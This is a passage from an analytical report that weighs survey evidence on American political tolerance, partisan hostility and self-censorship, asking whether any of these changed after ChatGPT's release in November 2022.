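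A method that lets people switch targets might be expected to produce erratic answers. Only 44% of those who answered in all four rounds chose the same group every time, even with racists, white supremacists and the Klan counted as one group. Mutz therefore estimated the measure's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not noise. Three rounds are enough to separate noise from real change. Let $\rho$ be the reliability, and let $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$ be the correlations between people's true opinions from one round to the next. If opinion in each round depends only on the round before, the correlations between the recorded answers are

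$$r_{12} = \rho s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho s_{12} s_{23},$$

and so $r_{12} r_{23} / r_{13} = \rho$. For example, correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.51 would give a reliability of about 0.7. Mutz obtained 0.69 from the first three rounds and 0.73 from the last three. The General Social Survey questions averaged 0.72 in a panel that NORC ran from 2006 to 2010, so the two methods are about equally reliable.

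In October 2022, half of all respondents chose a racist group. Among Democrats, 92% chose a group on the right. Among Republicans, 59% chose a group on the left and 41% chose one on the right, but racist groups were still the most common choice. The General Social Survey's questions about the racist are the ones on which tolerance fell, and Mutz concludes that they are now the part of the survey that best represents tolerance of disliked views.

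College graduates were more tolerant than non-graduates in every round, and Republicans were more tolerant than Democrats. Age mattered least, though people aged 45 and over were slightly more tolerant than younger people. Because age, education and party are related, Mutz also estimated their effects together for October 2022. Graduates were still more tolerant, by about the same margin for racist and non-racist groups. Older people were more tolerant only of racist groups. Democrats were less tolerant than independents of both kinds of group. Republicans were more tolerant than independents of racist groups but less tolerant of non-racist ones.

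Mutz suggests that the exception many people make for racist groups may have spilled over by making it easier to justify silencing other groups they dislike. This doesn't easily explain why Republicans, who made no special exception for racists, were also less tolerant of non-racist groups than independents were. Mutz also raises the possibility that strong attachment to either party lowers tolerance. Showing a spillover would require following people in a panel to see whether those who turned against the rights of racists later turned against the rights of others, but Mutz's evidence for it compares groups at one time.

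The panel also doesn't show whether overall tolerance rose or fell between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Mutz compares groups within each round and reports no test of change in the national average. A change in that average would also be hard to interpret, because the share choosing a racist group fell from 57% in April 2021 to 50% in October 2022. Racist groups get particularly little tolerance, so the average could have risen slightly without anyone becoming more tolerant of any group.

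### How much of the realignment survives

Mutz's results are best compared with the 1970s surveys by Sullivan and colleagues, which used the same method. According to Chong and colleagues, liberals were then about 10% more likely than conservatives to count as "more tolerant", people under 30 were about 15% more likely than people over 60, and people with some college were about 20% more likely than those with only grade school. Liberals, younger people and the more educated were therefore more tolerant even when people chose their own targets, although these differences weaken in models that include other characteristics.

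By both methods, younger people are now less tolerant of racists than older people are. For other targets, younger people still had a small lead in tolerance in the General Social Survey in 2018, while age made no difference in Mutz's panel. Liberals have also lost their lead in tolerance of racists in the General Social Survey, and in Mutz's panel Democrats were clearly less tolerant than Republicans. Some of that party gap could come from Democrats who don't call themselves liberal. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Political orientation — not party — intersects with political tolerance*, a summary of research by Philip Schwadel, reports that liberal Democrats were the most tolerant partisans and that moderates in the two parties were about equally tolerant.

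The claim about education has the weakest support. Researchers have long disputed whether education promotes tolerance of groups people really dislike (see Bobo and Licari, 1989). Mutz's results suggest that it does, even when the group is racist. If universities were teaching the new norm, college should have a weaker effect on tolerance among people under 45, but Mutz found no such difference. In the General Social Survey, however, young graduates are no longer more tolerant of the racist than non-graduates are. Sides (2017), in *The 40-year decline in the tolerance of college students, graphed*, found the same for 18-to-25-year-olds with some college, and a similar but milder pattern for the communist and the atheist. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Mutz's questions compare people who have all named a group they dislike, while the General Social Survey also includes people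 who don't mind racists much. If young graduates dislike racists more than other young people do, they could have stronger principles and still give no more tolerant answers about the racist.

It is also unsettled whether demeaning speech is a separate category. The 2021 experiment strongly supports the distinction for liberals, since it changed only the content of the speech. Mutz found that Democrats treated racist and non-racist groups much alike, and argues that Chong and colleagues have no data on groups other than racists. But Chong and colleagues' Californian experiments did cover gender and religion. Mutz's "non-racist" category excludes only racists, white supremacists and the Klan, so it could include right-wing groups that demean women or a religious minority. A Democrat who refused such a group a platform would be following the new norm against demeaning speech, not extending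 it to other speech.

A regular survey using the least-liked-group method could settle some of this, but Mutz notes that no ongoing survey has ever adopted it. The closest is FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), a quarterly poll of about 1,000 Americans. In early 2024, FIRE asked people to pick the most offensive belief from a list, and then whether someone who held it should be allowed to speak or teach. Of those polled, 52% would not allow the speech and 69% would not allow the person to teach at their local college. Among Democrats, 71% opposed letting the person teach, compared with 73% of Republicans. This party difference is much smaller than the one in Mutz's panel, but the questions differ too much to show that the gap closed after ChatGPT arrived.

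## Young people's support for offensive speech before and after 2022

The steepest recent falls in tolerance appear in surveys of young Americans, which were conducted both before and after ChatGPT's release. Young people also use chatbots the most, so if chatbots make people less tolerant, the effect should be easiest to find among them.

### The case for a sharp fall

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank now based at Vanderbilt University, surveyed people in 33 countries in February 2021 and in 33 countries in October 2024, through the polling company YouGov and its partners. Both rounds covered 31 of the same countries. More than 52,000 people took part in the second round, according to Latham.

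Both rounds asked about five kinds of public statement: criticism of the government, insults to the national flag, support for homosexual relationships, statements offensive to minority groups, and statements offensive to the respondent's own religion or beliefs. For each kind, respondents chose whether people should be able to say such things publicly or the government should be able to prevent them "in some circumstances".

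Among Americans aged 18 to 34, the share who would allow insults to the flag fell from 71% in 2021 to 43% in 2024. Mchangama, who directs the think tank, reports that the share who would allow statements offensive to religion fell from 71% to 57%, and that support for allowing pro-LGBTQ+ speech fell by 20 points. In 2024, only 47% of this age group would allow statements offensive to minorities, compared with 70% of people over 55.

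Chance can't explain falls this large. With 52,000 respondents in 33 countries, the sample averaged about 1,600 per country. If three in ten of the Americans were under 35, and the first round was about as big as the second, about 450 young Americans answered in each round. The standard error of the change is then about 3.2 points, so the fall on the flag question is nearly nine standard errors and the fall on the religion question is more than four.

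The fall also looks recent. *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2021) compared the first round with Pew's 2015 results and found that support for free speech had not generally declined across countries. Americans were about as willing as before to allow statements offensive to minorities. In 2021, young Americans were also about as willing as the whole American sample to allow insults to the flag (71% and 72%).

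FIRE's yearly survey of college students seems to show more precisely when the change happened. FIRE and the polling company College Pulse ask how acceptable it is for students to shout down a speaker, to block other students from attending a speech, or to use violence to stop one. The table gives the share who answered "always", "sometimes" or "rarely" acceptable rather than "never". The figures up to 2025 come from FIRE's *2026 College Free Speech Rankings*, and those for 2026 from The College Fix's *31 percent of students say some level of violence acceptable*.

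| Survey year | Shouting down a speaker | Blocking other students | Using violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| 2022 | 62% | 37% | 20% |
| 2023 | 63% | 45% | 27% |
| 2024 | 68% | 52% | 32% |
| 2025 | 71% | 54% | 34% |
| 2026 | 69% | 50% | 31% |

FIRE published the 2022 results that September, so all the interviews came before ChatGPT. The 2024 interviews ran from January 25 to June 17, according to FIRE's *2025 College Free Speech Rankings* (2024), and the 2025 interviews ran from January 3 to June 5. Each of these surveys included between 45,000 and 69,000 students, so sampling error is well under one percentage point. Acceptance of all three tactics was at its lowest in the last survey before ChatGPT's release and then rose three years in a row, which is what we would expect if chatbots were the cause.

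### What the questions measure

FIRE's three questions are about protest tactics, a slightly different subject from political tolerance. For example, a student may want the college to let a racist speak and still think it's acceptable to drown out the speech.

The headline figures also depend heavily on people who answered "rarely". In 2025, 34% accepted violence, with 2% answering "always", 13% "sometimes" and 19% "rarely". Someone who chose "rarely" may have been thinking of a speaker urging a crowd to attack people, an exception many tolerant people would accept. The share who answered "always" or "sometimes" was 15% in both 2025 and 2026, so the whole decline in the latest survey was in "rarely".

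Far fewer students say they would disrupt a speech themselves than say that shouting down a speaker is acceptable. In March 2024, 8% told the polling company Ipsos that they would try to stop or disrupt a speech by someone they opposed, while 51% would do nothing and 23% would boycott the event (Knight Foundation, *College Student Views on Free Expression and Campus Speech 2024*, 2024). Some students may be unwilling to admit that they would disrupt a speech, but the gap between 8% and the 68% who accepted shouting down in FIRE's survey that spring is too wide for that to be the main reason.

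The norm against demeaning minorities, which Chong and colleagues use to explain falling tolerance of racists, doesn't explain why young people in the Future of Free Speech surveys became less willing to allow insults to the flag, let alone statements in favour of homosexual relationships. Mchangama suggests that young Americans are drifting to the right, noting that support for same-sex marriage among 18-to-29-year-olds fell from 79% in 2018 to 71% in 2022. That drift would fit the survey results, but it began before ChatGPT's release. Careless answers, a known problem in online samples of young adults, could have exaggerated the falls if they became more common. But random answering pulls a share towards 50%, so it couldn't on its own have reduced support for allowing insults to the flag to 43%.

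The share of Americans who would allow criticism of the government held steady, at 88% in 2021 and 89% in 2024. The country as a whole did not turn against free speech in general, whatever changed among young people.

Both organisations campaign for free speech, and they are connected, since Mchangama is also a senior fellow at FIRE. Such groups have an interest in alarming results, and they choose the questions and the headlines. But a slanted question asked unchanged each year should affect the level more than the trend. FIRE also publishes its full results and has reported good news. In 2022 it announced that students had become less supportive of disruption, which Times Higher Education (2022) reported under the headline *US students 'becoming more tolerant' of free speech*.

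### The Knight surveys

The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and free expression, has paid for surveys of American students since 2016. Gallup ran the first three, and Ipsos ran the 2021 and 2024 surveys. One question asks whether it is more important for colleges to expose students to all types of speech, even if they find it offensive, or to protect them by prohibiting offensive speech.

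Between 2016 and 2019, about four in five students chose exposure to offensive speech. Only 59% did in 2021, and 54% in 2024. The drop after 2019 is mostly an artefact, because in 2021 the survey began to offer "no opinion" as an answer, and 17% chose it. Among students who chose a side, the share for exposure was about 81% in 2019, 73% in 2021 and 67% in 2024. This comparison assumes that students without an opinion would have split the same way as the rest if made to choose, and it ignores any effect of the change of polling company.

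On these figures, support for letting students be exposed to offensive speech fell by about 4 points a year before 2021 and by about 2 points a year afterwards. The share of Black students who wanted colleges to protect students from such speech rose steadily, from 28% in 2019 to 36% in 2021 and 43% in 2024, even though the new "no opinion" option should have lowered it in 2021. Other attitudes, including those towards speech codes and withdrawing invitations to speakers, hardly changed after 2021.

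The Knight surveys therefore support a modest decline that was under way before ChatGPT's release. They give no sign that it sped up afterwards.

### When the answers changed

ChatGPT was released 21 months after the first round of the Future of Free Speech survey and 23 months before the second. The entire 28-point fall on the flag question could have happened before the release or after it.

Comparing countries gives a little evidence about whether chatbots reduced tolerance. The Future of Free Speech (2025) found the largest falls in overall support in Japan, Israel and the United States, and the largest rises in Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, which still rank near the bottom. An article in Reason adds that twice as many countries had a substantial fall as a substantial rise. Even so, tolerance of most kinds of sensitive statement was stable in most countries. Chatbots became available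 in much of the world within a few months, so a strong general effect should have produced falls in more places. Israel was also at war during the second round of the survey.

If chatbots were causing the rise in acceptance of disruption, the rise should have sped up as more people used them, but FIRE's yearly surveys show that it slowed and then reversed. The share of students accepting blocking rose by 8 points in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, then fell by 4 in 2026. Over the same years, the share accepting violence rose by 7, 5 and 2 points, then fell by 3. Pew's surveys show that chatbot use among American adults grew throughout those years. Students took up chatbots faster than other adults, and an effect could wear off with familiarity, but these figures do not fit the simplest version of the chatbot explanation.

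The rise also looks larger when measured from 2022, because 2022 was a low year. About half of the jump in 2023 reversed the previous year's drop. Between 2021 and 2023, acceptance of blocking rose by 4 points and acceptance of violence by 3, while acceptance of shouting down fell by 3. FIRE's sample also grew from 55 campuses in 2020 to 257 in 2024. FIRE weights the answers to represent all undergraduates at four-year colleges, which reduces the effect of the changing mix of campuses but may not remove it.

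Several other events could have moved students' answers. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza, the share of students who found the Israeli-Palestinian conflict hard to discuss on campus rose from 26% to 54%. In spring 2024, students at many colleges set up protest camps, and FIRE reopened its survey on those campuses during the protests. At the University of Southern California, which had cancelled a student's graduation speech, the share who thought the administration "not at all" likely to defend a speaker's rights rose from 3% before the camps began to 23% afterwards. Answers to questions about campus speech can evidently change a lot within a few weeks. The camps could not have affected the Knight survey, which Ipsos finished on March 28, before they began, but the war was already five months old by then.

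The war can't explain the rise between 2022 and 2023, which came before it. That jump was the first and largest, and it has no obvious cause apart from a rebound from a low year.

Students' support for allowing each of FIRE's six hypothetical speakers fell between 2024 and 2025, and it fell more for the liberal speakers. The share who would allow a speaker who had called the Catholic Church a paedophilic institution fell from 49% to 38%. A presidential election and a change of administration took place in the same period. According to The Washington Times (2025), FIRE considered the Trump administration's cuts to university funding the largest factor in the drop, and conservative students led that year's rise in acceptance of violence. FIRE's explanation fits the dates, but other explanations would too, and FIRE didn't ask students in its survey why they changed their minds.

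The decline in 2026 followed the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist who was shot while speaking at Utah Valley University in September 2025. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *Florida university speech ranks above national average, damaged by incidents* that the share of Utah Valley students who thought violence was never acceptable rose from 81% to 94%. Only 204 students there answered in 2026, but a 13-point change is too large to be chance. Nationally, the share rose from 66% to 69%.

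### Whom students have in mind

FIRE's questions about tactics don't name the speaker, so each student has to imagine one. A national survey experiment tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 4,188 American adults to one of two versions of the questions. One version asked about an unspecified public speaker. The other, like the least-liked-group method, asked about a speaker making whichever statement on a list the respondent found most offensive, such as a claim that America deserved the September 11 attacks.

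More respondents accepted each tactic when the speaker was offensive. The share who thought shouting down a speaker could be acceptable was 44% in the first version and 54% in the second, which had the offensive speaker, and the share for violence was 16% and 20%. The difference for shouting down is about as large as the rise in FIRE's figure between 2022 and 2025. If students picture more hateful speakers than they did in 2022, perhaps because of the arguments over Gaza, FIRE's figures could rise without any change in how students would treat a particular speaker. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the difference for violence is only about 5 points, while FIRE's figure for violence rose 14 points.

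When the question didn't specify a speaker, young liberals were more accepting of disruption than young moderates and conservatives. The gap closed when everyone had in mind a speaker they found offensive, mainly because young moderates and conservatives became more accepting of disruption. An abstract question can therefore make intolerance look particular to the young left when it is more widespread.

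In both versions, the youngest adults were the most accepting of disruption. Members of Generation Z (aged 18 to 26 in this comparison) answered questions about blocking and violence similarly whether or not they were in college. This is evidence against explanations that depend on what happens inside universities, and it is consistent with influences that reach all young people, such as social media or chatbots. But the experiment took place only once, so it can't show whether the age gap opened before or after ChatGPT's release. In the General Social Survey, young people had already become less tolerant of racists than older people by 2018.

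## How people feel about the other party

Democrats and Republicans have grown much colder towards each other since the 1970s, which is not the same as becoming less tolerant. Most of the evidence comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of the American electorate.

### The feeling thermometer

ANES interviewers ask respondents to rate groups from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". A rating above 50 means the respondent feels warmly towards the group, a rating below 50 means they don't care much for it, and 50 means neither. To calculate affective polarization, researchers subtract each respondent's rating of the other party from their rating of their own party, then average the differences.

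Suppose a survey has two respondents. A Democrat rates the Democratic Party 80 and the Republican Party 30, a gap of 50. A Republican rates the Republican Party 60 and the Democratic Party 40, a gap of 20. Affective polarization, measured as the average gap, is 35. If the Democrat becomes disappointed with the Democratic Party and lowers its rating to 65, the average falls to 27.5, although neither respondent feels warmer towards the other party.

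Something like this may have happened recently. AP-NORC polls reported by Fox News (2026) show that the share of Democrats with a favourable view of their own party fell from 85% in September 2024 to 67% in October 2025, and was 70% in February 2026. It is therefore safer to look at ratings of the other party separately.

### American ratings from 1978 to 2024

In 1978, Americans who identified with a party rated it 70.7 on average and rated the other party 48.0, close to neutral. In 2024 the averages were 70.1 and 20.6, according to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*. The gap grew from 22.7 to 49.5 points, almost entirely because ratings of the other party fell.

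These figures appear to combine people who spoke to an interviewer with people who filled in the survey themselves. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) separates the two groups. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, the average rating of the other party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. People who filled in the survey themselves rated it 6 to 8 points lower. ANES also asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and about the two parties afterwards, which may account for some of the early decline.

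The way people take the survey has a large effect on the size of the trend. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, compared people whom ANES interviewed in person with people who answered online in the same year. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was 7.9 points wider online in 2012 and 8.8 points wider in 2016. The pandemic stopped in-person interviews in 2020, so comparing 2020 with 1980 mixes real change with the effect of moving online. The raw gap widened by 27.1 points over those forty years, but Tyler and Iyengar estimated that it would have widened by 18.9 points if everyone had continued to answer in person.

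That estimate relies on 1,747 partisans who answered online in both 2016 and 2020. Their gap widened by 9.0 points on average, and Tyler and Iyengar inferred a similar rise of 9.6 points for the people interviewed in person in 2016. If this is right, about half of the forty-year increase happened from 2016 to 2020, the fastest period on record, which ended two years before ChatGPT's release.

Tyler and Iyengar also tested other ways ANES might exaggerate the trend. ANES respondents are more likely than General Social Survey respondents to call themselves strong partisans, but correcting for this reduced the rise since 1978 by only about 5%. They also ran an experiment with 1,000 people to check whether a long political questionnaire stirs up partisan feeling before people reach the thermometer. Half answered some 40 political questions first, and half answered questions about phones, food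 and leisure. The political questions did not widen the gap.

The change between 2020 and 2024 is harder to establish. Tyler and Iyengar put the gap at 51 points in 2020, and the Arizona figures put it at 49.5 in 2024. The return of in-person interviews should have lowered the 2024 figure a little, so the gap probably stayed about level. The in-person ratings of the other party fit this fairly well. They fell by only 5 points between 2016 and 2024, but the gap had already widened by more than 9 points by 2020, so the ratings could not have fallen further after 2020 unless people had also warmed to their own party by then.

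### Weekly tracking since September 2022

ANES runs too rarely to show what happened in the months after ChatGPT's release. The Polarization Research Lab, a joint centre of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Dartmouth College and Stanford University, has surveyed about 1,000 people from YouGov's panel every week since September 2022, about eleven weeks before the release. Its surveys therefore cover almost the whole period in which chatbots have spread.

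The lab's thermometer question is about "Democrats" and "Republicans", not the parties. It counts people who lean towards a party as partisans and leaves out pure independents. It also drops anyone who prefers the other side, which gives them a negative score. Excluding them raises the average somewhat and could hide part of a change if many partisans turned against their own party.

Party hostility barely changed between September 15, 2022 and October 3, 2023. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) analysed 45,095 survey responses from that period, excluding people who failed an attention check. Affective polarization rose and fell by only one or two points from month to month, and when it changed, it moved in the same direction for Democrats and Republicans.

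Even this movement is probably partly chance. The sample averages roughly 3,000 partisans a month. If the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of about 30 points, the standard error is $30/\sqrt{3000} \approx 0.55$ points for a monthly average and about 0.8 points for the difference between two months. Weighting the sample to make it representative increases these errors further.

Elections didn't change the series much either, which makes it useful for detecting other influences. The Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Shows That Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent* reports that hostility hardly changed across 66,000 interviews from before and after the 2022 midterms. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2024), in *Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?*, found no difference in affective polarization before and after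 the November 2024 presidential election.

The 2024 defeat made Democrats about 5% colder towards fellow Democrats. Republicans warmed by a similar amount, towards Democrats according to the election report, but towards their own party according to Dartmouth's *Voters' Views of Their Own Party Shift After 2024 Election* (2024). In both accounts, neither party became more hostile to the other.

The weekly surveys rule out a large early effect of chatbots on the national gap, but not a modest one. If chatbots affect only their users, a 2-point rise in the gap by July 2023, when 18% of adults had tried ChatGPT, would have required an average rise of 11 points among users, more than the entire rise between 2016 and 2020. By August 2024, when a third of adults had used a chatbot, an average rise of 6 points among users would have been enough. These analyses could also have missed a slow drift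 between October 2023 and the 2024 election.

Relations may have worsened since then. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported in June 2026 that Democrats and Republicans distrusted the opposing partisans in their own states more than in autumn 2024. However, distrust is a different measure from the thermometer ratings, and the presidency changed hands between the two dates.

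### Other countries

People in most rich countries started using the internet, smartphones and social media at about the same time as Americans. If one of these technologies were the main cause of hostility between parties, that hostility should have risen in most of those countries. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* by combining 149 surveys from 12 countries.

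Many of these countries have more than two large parties, so the calculation needs an extra step. Boxell and colleagues average a respondent's ratings of all the other parties, giving more weight to parties with more supporters. Someone who rates their own party 80, a second party 40 and a third party 20, where the second has twice as many supporters as the third, gets a score of

$$80 - \frac{2 \times 40 + 1 \times 20}{3} \approx 47.$$

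The table shows the average change in affective polarization in points per decade, from the first survey in each country (between 1967 and 1993) to the last. All the surveys predate ChatGPT's release.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Surveys after 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 | 5 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 | 3 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 | 4 |
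| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 | 5 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 | 5 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 | 6 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 | 3 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 | 7 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 | 5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 | 3 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 | 18 |

Over the whole period, hostility rose in six countries and fell in six, which is hard to reconcile with a single worldwide cause. Hostility did not rise more in countries where the share of people getting news online grew fastest. The changes that accompanied rising hostility were mainly political and demographic, such as politicians of different parties moving further apart. In a 2020 draft that covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits causes particular to the United States better than universal ones.

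The figures after 2000 fit a common cause better, since ten of the twelve trends point upwards. But several countries have only three or four surveys in those years, and only the American rise and the German fall are clearly distinguishable from no change. Hostility barely changed in Australia, Britain, Norway and Switzerland while their populations went online. A technology could still have added to hostility in places where politics was already turning bitter, even if it didn't drive hostility everywhere.

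*Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* summarises earlier research as finding that American polarization is not especially high by international standards but has grown faster than anywhere else. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports estimates for 53 countries, with high levels in Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya and low ones in the Netherlands and Japan. Many countries still have no estimates, so claims about "worldwide" hostility mostly describe richer democracies.

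Researchers could eventually use the same comparison to test the effect of chatbots, given surveys from before and after November 2022 in countries where people adopted chatbots at different speeds.

### What a low rating means

Good Authority cites research suggesting that people who rate "the Republican Party" are thinking of its leaders and activists rather than ordinary Republicans, and notes that people rate the other party lower than they rate its supporters. The lab's figures are consistent with this. After the 2024 election, Republicans gave "Democrats" an average rating of 30.3, roughly ten points above what ANES respondents who answered alone gave the opposing party, although the samples also differ.

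A Spanish panel study, *Economic Threats, Political and National Identification Predict Affective Polarization*, found average polarization of 0.41 towards politicians and 0.36 towards ordinary partisans. People who scored high on one usually scored high on the other (the correlation was 0.79), so the party thermometer probably tracks feelings about ordinary voters but makes those feelings look colder than they are.

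The political scientist Fiorina (2024) objects that a rating has no consequences for the person giving it, so people can use it to cheer for their party, as sports fans might give a rival's supporters zero without meaning much by it. This could explain many of the zeros. The share of partisans giving the other party a rating of 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, though some of that rise must come from the survey's move online. But cheering could explain the whole trend only if people did it much more than they used to, which would itself be a change in how they feel about politics.

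Thermometer ratings also don't distinguish hatred from weary disapproval. Someone furious with a party and someone who has given up on it could both rate it 20, so *Beyond Valence* argues that researchers should measure how heated a feeling is as well as how negative it is.

### Dislike and intolerance

Average tolerance on the General Social Survey's named-group questions rose between 1976 and 2014, over nearly the same years in which Americans grew colder towards the other party. Coldness towards the other party is therefore not the same thing as intolerance, since for most of the record one grew while the other fell.

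This comparison has a weakness, because the General Social Survey has no questions about Democrats or Republicans. The lab's weekly survey comes closer to measuring what people would do to the other side. It includes a question on whether the government should be able to censor media sources that attack the respondent's own party more than the other party. Over the first year, 18.5% agreed, so most people who felt cold towards the other party did not want to censor hostile media.

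Holliday and colleagues also divided respondents into thirds by affective polarization. The most polarized third were the most likely to support this kind of censorship, so dislike and intolerance are at least slightly related. The differences were small, though, and the pattern didn't hold for other ways of mistreating opponents. The least polarized third gave the most support to closing polling stations in the other party's areas and to political violence.

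Support for the four violations of democratic norms in the survey, including censorship, rose slowly while hostility stayed level. Holliday and colleagues describe attitudes as stable, with weekly increases of 0.02 to 0.07 percentage points. That adds up to 1 to 4 points a year, which is not trivial when support starts between 8% and 19%. The rise was weaker among people the lab interviewed more than once, so part of it may reflect changes in who answered.

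## Talking to, trusting and speaking freely with people who disagree

Tolerance also matters in everyday life, when people decide whether to tell a colleague their political views and whether to listen when the colleague disagrees. Some surveys ask people about their own conversations, or how far they trust people unlike themselves. Others ask whether they feel free to speak, or whether their fellow citizens have become intolerant. Answers to the last two questions describe how tolerant other people seem, which can change without anyone becoming less tolerant.

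### Feeling free to speak one's mind

In his 1954 survey, Stouffer also asked Americans whether they felt "as free to speak your mind as you used to", and 13% felt less free. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson 2025) reports that 46% felt less free in 2020. It treats the question as a measure of self-censorship, which means holding back one's political views for fear of the consequences.

Americans felt freer amid the anti-communism of 1954 than in 2020. An earlier study by Gibson had already found that they felt less free in 2005 than in 1954, and *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism* (Stevens, 2019) summarises his explanation. In 1954 intolerance fell almost entirely on communists, and few Americans were communists or sympathised with them. Later, people disliked many different groups, so more Americans belonged to a group that somebody else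 wanted to silence. Gibson also found that people who felt unfree tended to be more intolerant of groups they disliked.

Stouffer's question asks respondents to compare the present with their own past, so the answers don't show how many people hold back in any one year. Someone who has always kept quiet can truthfully say they feel as free as ever, while someone who has become slightly more careful counts as less free. For a 20-year-old, "used to" means their school years. Nostalgia could also raise the share who say they feel less free, just as it may lead people to say that morals have declined.

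### Who held back in 1987 and in 2022

Gibson mainly compares a 1987 survey with one that NORC ran in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. Both included extra Black respondents, so Gibson could compare Black and white Americans reliably.

In 2022, about 60% of white Americans felt less free to speak than they used to, compared with about 40% of Black Americans. The white figure had risen by nearly 45 points since 1987 and the Black figure by 14, which implies that roughly 15% of white Americans and 26% of Black Americans felt this way in 1987. The gap between the two groups had therefore reversed by 2022. These figures also imply that nearly all of the rise since 1954 came after 1987. If the 2020 and 2022 surveys are comparable, the national figure was still rising in the last two years before ChatGPT.

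Gibson also used questions about five settings, from talking with one's immediate family to speaking publicly in the community:

| Reluctance to express political views | 1987 | July 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant in none of the five settings | 72.0% | 23.5% |
| Reluctant in all five | 5.6% | 27.4% |
| White Americans reluctant with co-workers | 12.8% | 57.3% |
| Black Americans reluctant with co-workers | 23.1% | 43.9% |

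The surveys probably overstate these rises. In 1987, respondents answered yes or no, but in 2022 they said how worried they were, and Gibson counted any degree of worry as reluctance. A person who was "a little" worried might well have answered no in 1987. The 1987 interviews were also face to face, whereas most people answered online in 2022. Gibson acknowledges these differences but argues that most of the changes are too big for them to explain. The reversal between Black and white Americans is more reliable than either rise on its own, because both groups went through the same changes in method.

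In 1987, older Black Americans held back from speaking freely more than younger ones, and age made no difference among white Americans. By 2022, younger people of both races held back more than older people. More educated people also held back more in 2022, but political party made no difference.

Gibson thinks self-censorship rose mainly because the parties have grown more hostile to each other, so saying something unpopular has worse consequences. Hostility and self-censorship rose together, but so did many other things over the same decades. In both 1987 and 2020, people who felt more hostile towards the other side were no more likely to censor themselves. Gibson replies that self-censorship depends on how polarized a person's surroundings are, which neither survey measured.

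Another possibility is that people have stopped saying things they now expect others to find demeaning. The groups that held back most in 2022 were white, young and educated. According to Chong and colleagues, these groups also turned most sharply against racist speech. Someone who no longer tells a certain kind of joke at work might say they feel less free, even if they agree with the norm. Gibson allows that some self-censorship may be trivial in this way, while some may silence minorities on serious issues such as abortion or gun ownership. Gibson's questions don't cover what people are holding back, so they can't show which kind is more common.

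The share of Germans who felt they could express their political opinions freely also fell, from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021, according to research by Menzner and Traunmüller that Gibson cites. The 1971 figure covers only West Germans, because the country was then divided. The German question is in one way better than Stouffer's, since it is about how free people feel now and not about a change they have to remember. In Germany, unlike in Gibson's American surveys, the answers differ by party, and people who identify with the right-wing populist AfD are more likely to feel unfree.

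All of these readings come from before ChatGPT's release. In a later survey, conducted in 2024 by the American think tank Populace and also cited by Gibson, 61% of Americans said they had avoided expressing themselves because others might find their view offensive. The share was highest in Generation Z, at 72%. Populace and Gibson asked different questions, so their surveys can't show whether self-censorship has grown since 2022, but young people were already the most reluctant to speak before they had chatbots.

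### Conversations across party lines

Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, found that Americans talk about politics more than they used to. If they were increasingly afraid to speak, we might expect them to talk about it less, especially with opponents.

Mutz surveyed a national sample shortly before the 1996 presidential election and repeated the survey at the same point before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order. It worked as follows:

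1. Respondents named up to three people with whom they talked about politics.
2. They answered questions about each person's party, preferred candidate and level of agreement with them.
3. Mutz used the answers to classify each person as like-minded, opposing or neutral.

The average number of discussion partners rose from 1.66 in 1996 to 2.01 in 2020, and the share of people who could not name anyone fell from 24% to 13%. The 1996 interviews were all by telephone, so in 2020 Mutz randomly assigned people who could be reached either way to a telephone or an online interview. Those who answered by telephone in 2020 named an average of 2.20 partners, so the change of method had hidden part of the rise.

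Nearly all of the extra discussion partners were like-minded. The number of opposing partners hardly changed, and the number of neutral ones fell. Talk across party lines therefore did not decline between 1996 and 2020, but it became a smaller share of political talk, which grew overall. Mutz suggests that most of this cross-party talk was not by choice, because people run into opponents at work or in the family.

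These results are compatible with Gibson's if people talk more freely with those who agree with them and more cautiously with everyone else. People may also name an opponent as a discussion partner without being frank with them. Gibson describes an experiment by Carlson and Settle in which expecting disagreement was the strongest of several reasons for people to hide their real views in an imagined conversation.

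Mutz also asked respondents about the rights of political groups they disliked. Tolerance was about 9% lower in 2020 than in 1996, a change of more than three standard errors. This is some of the best evidence that tolerance fell before chatbots, because asking about disliked groups avoids the main objection to the General Social Survey. But it comes from two surveys 24 years apart, so the fall could have happened at any time in between. The sampling method also changed, and Mutz did not weight the answers, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

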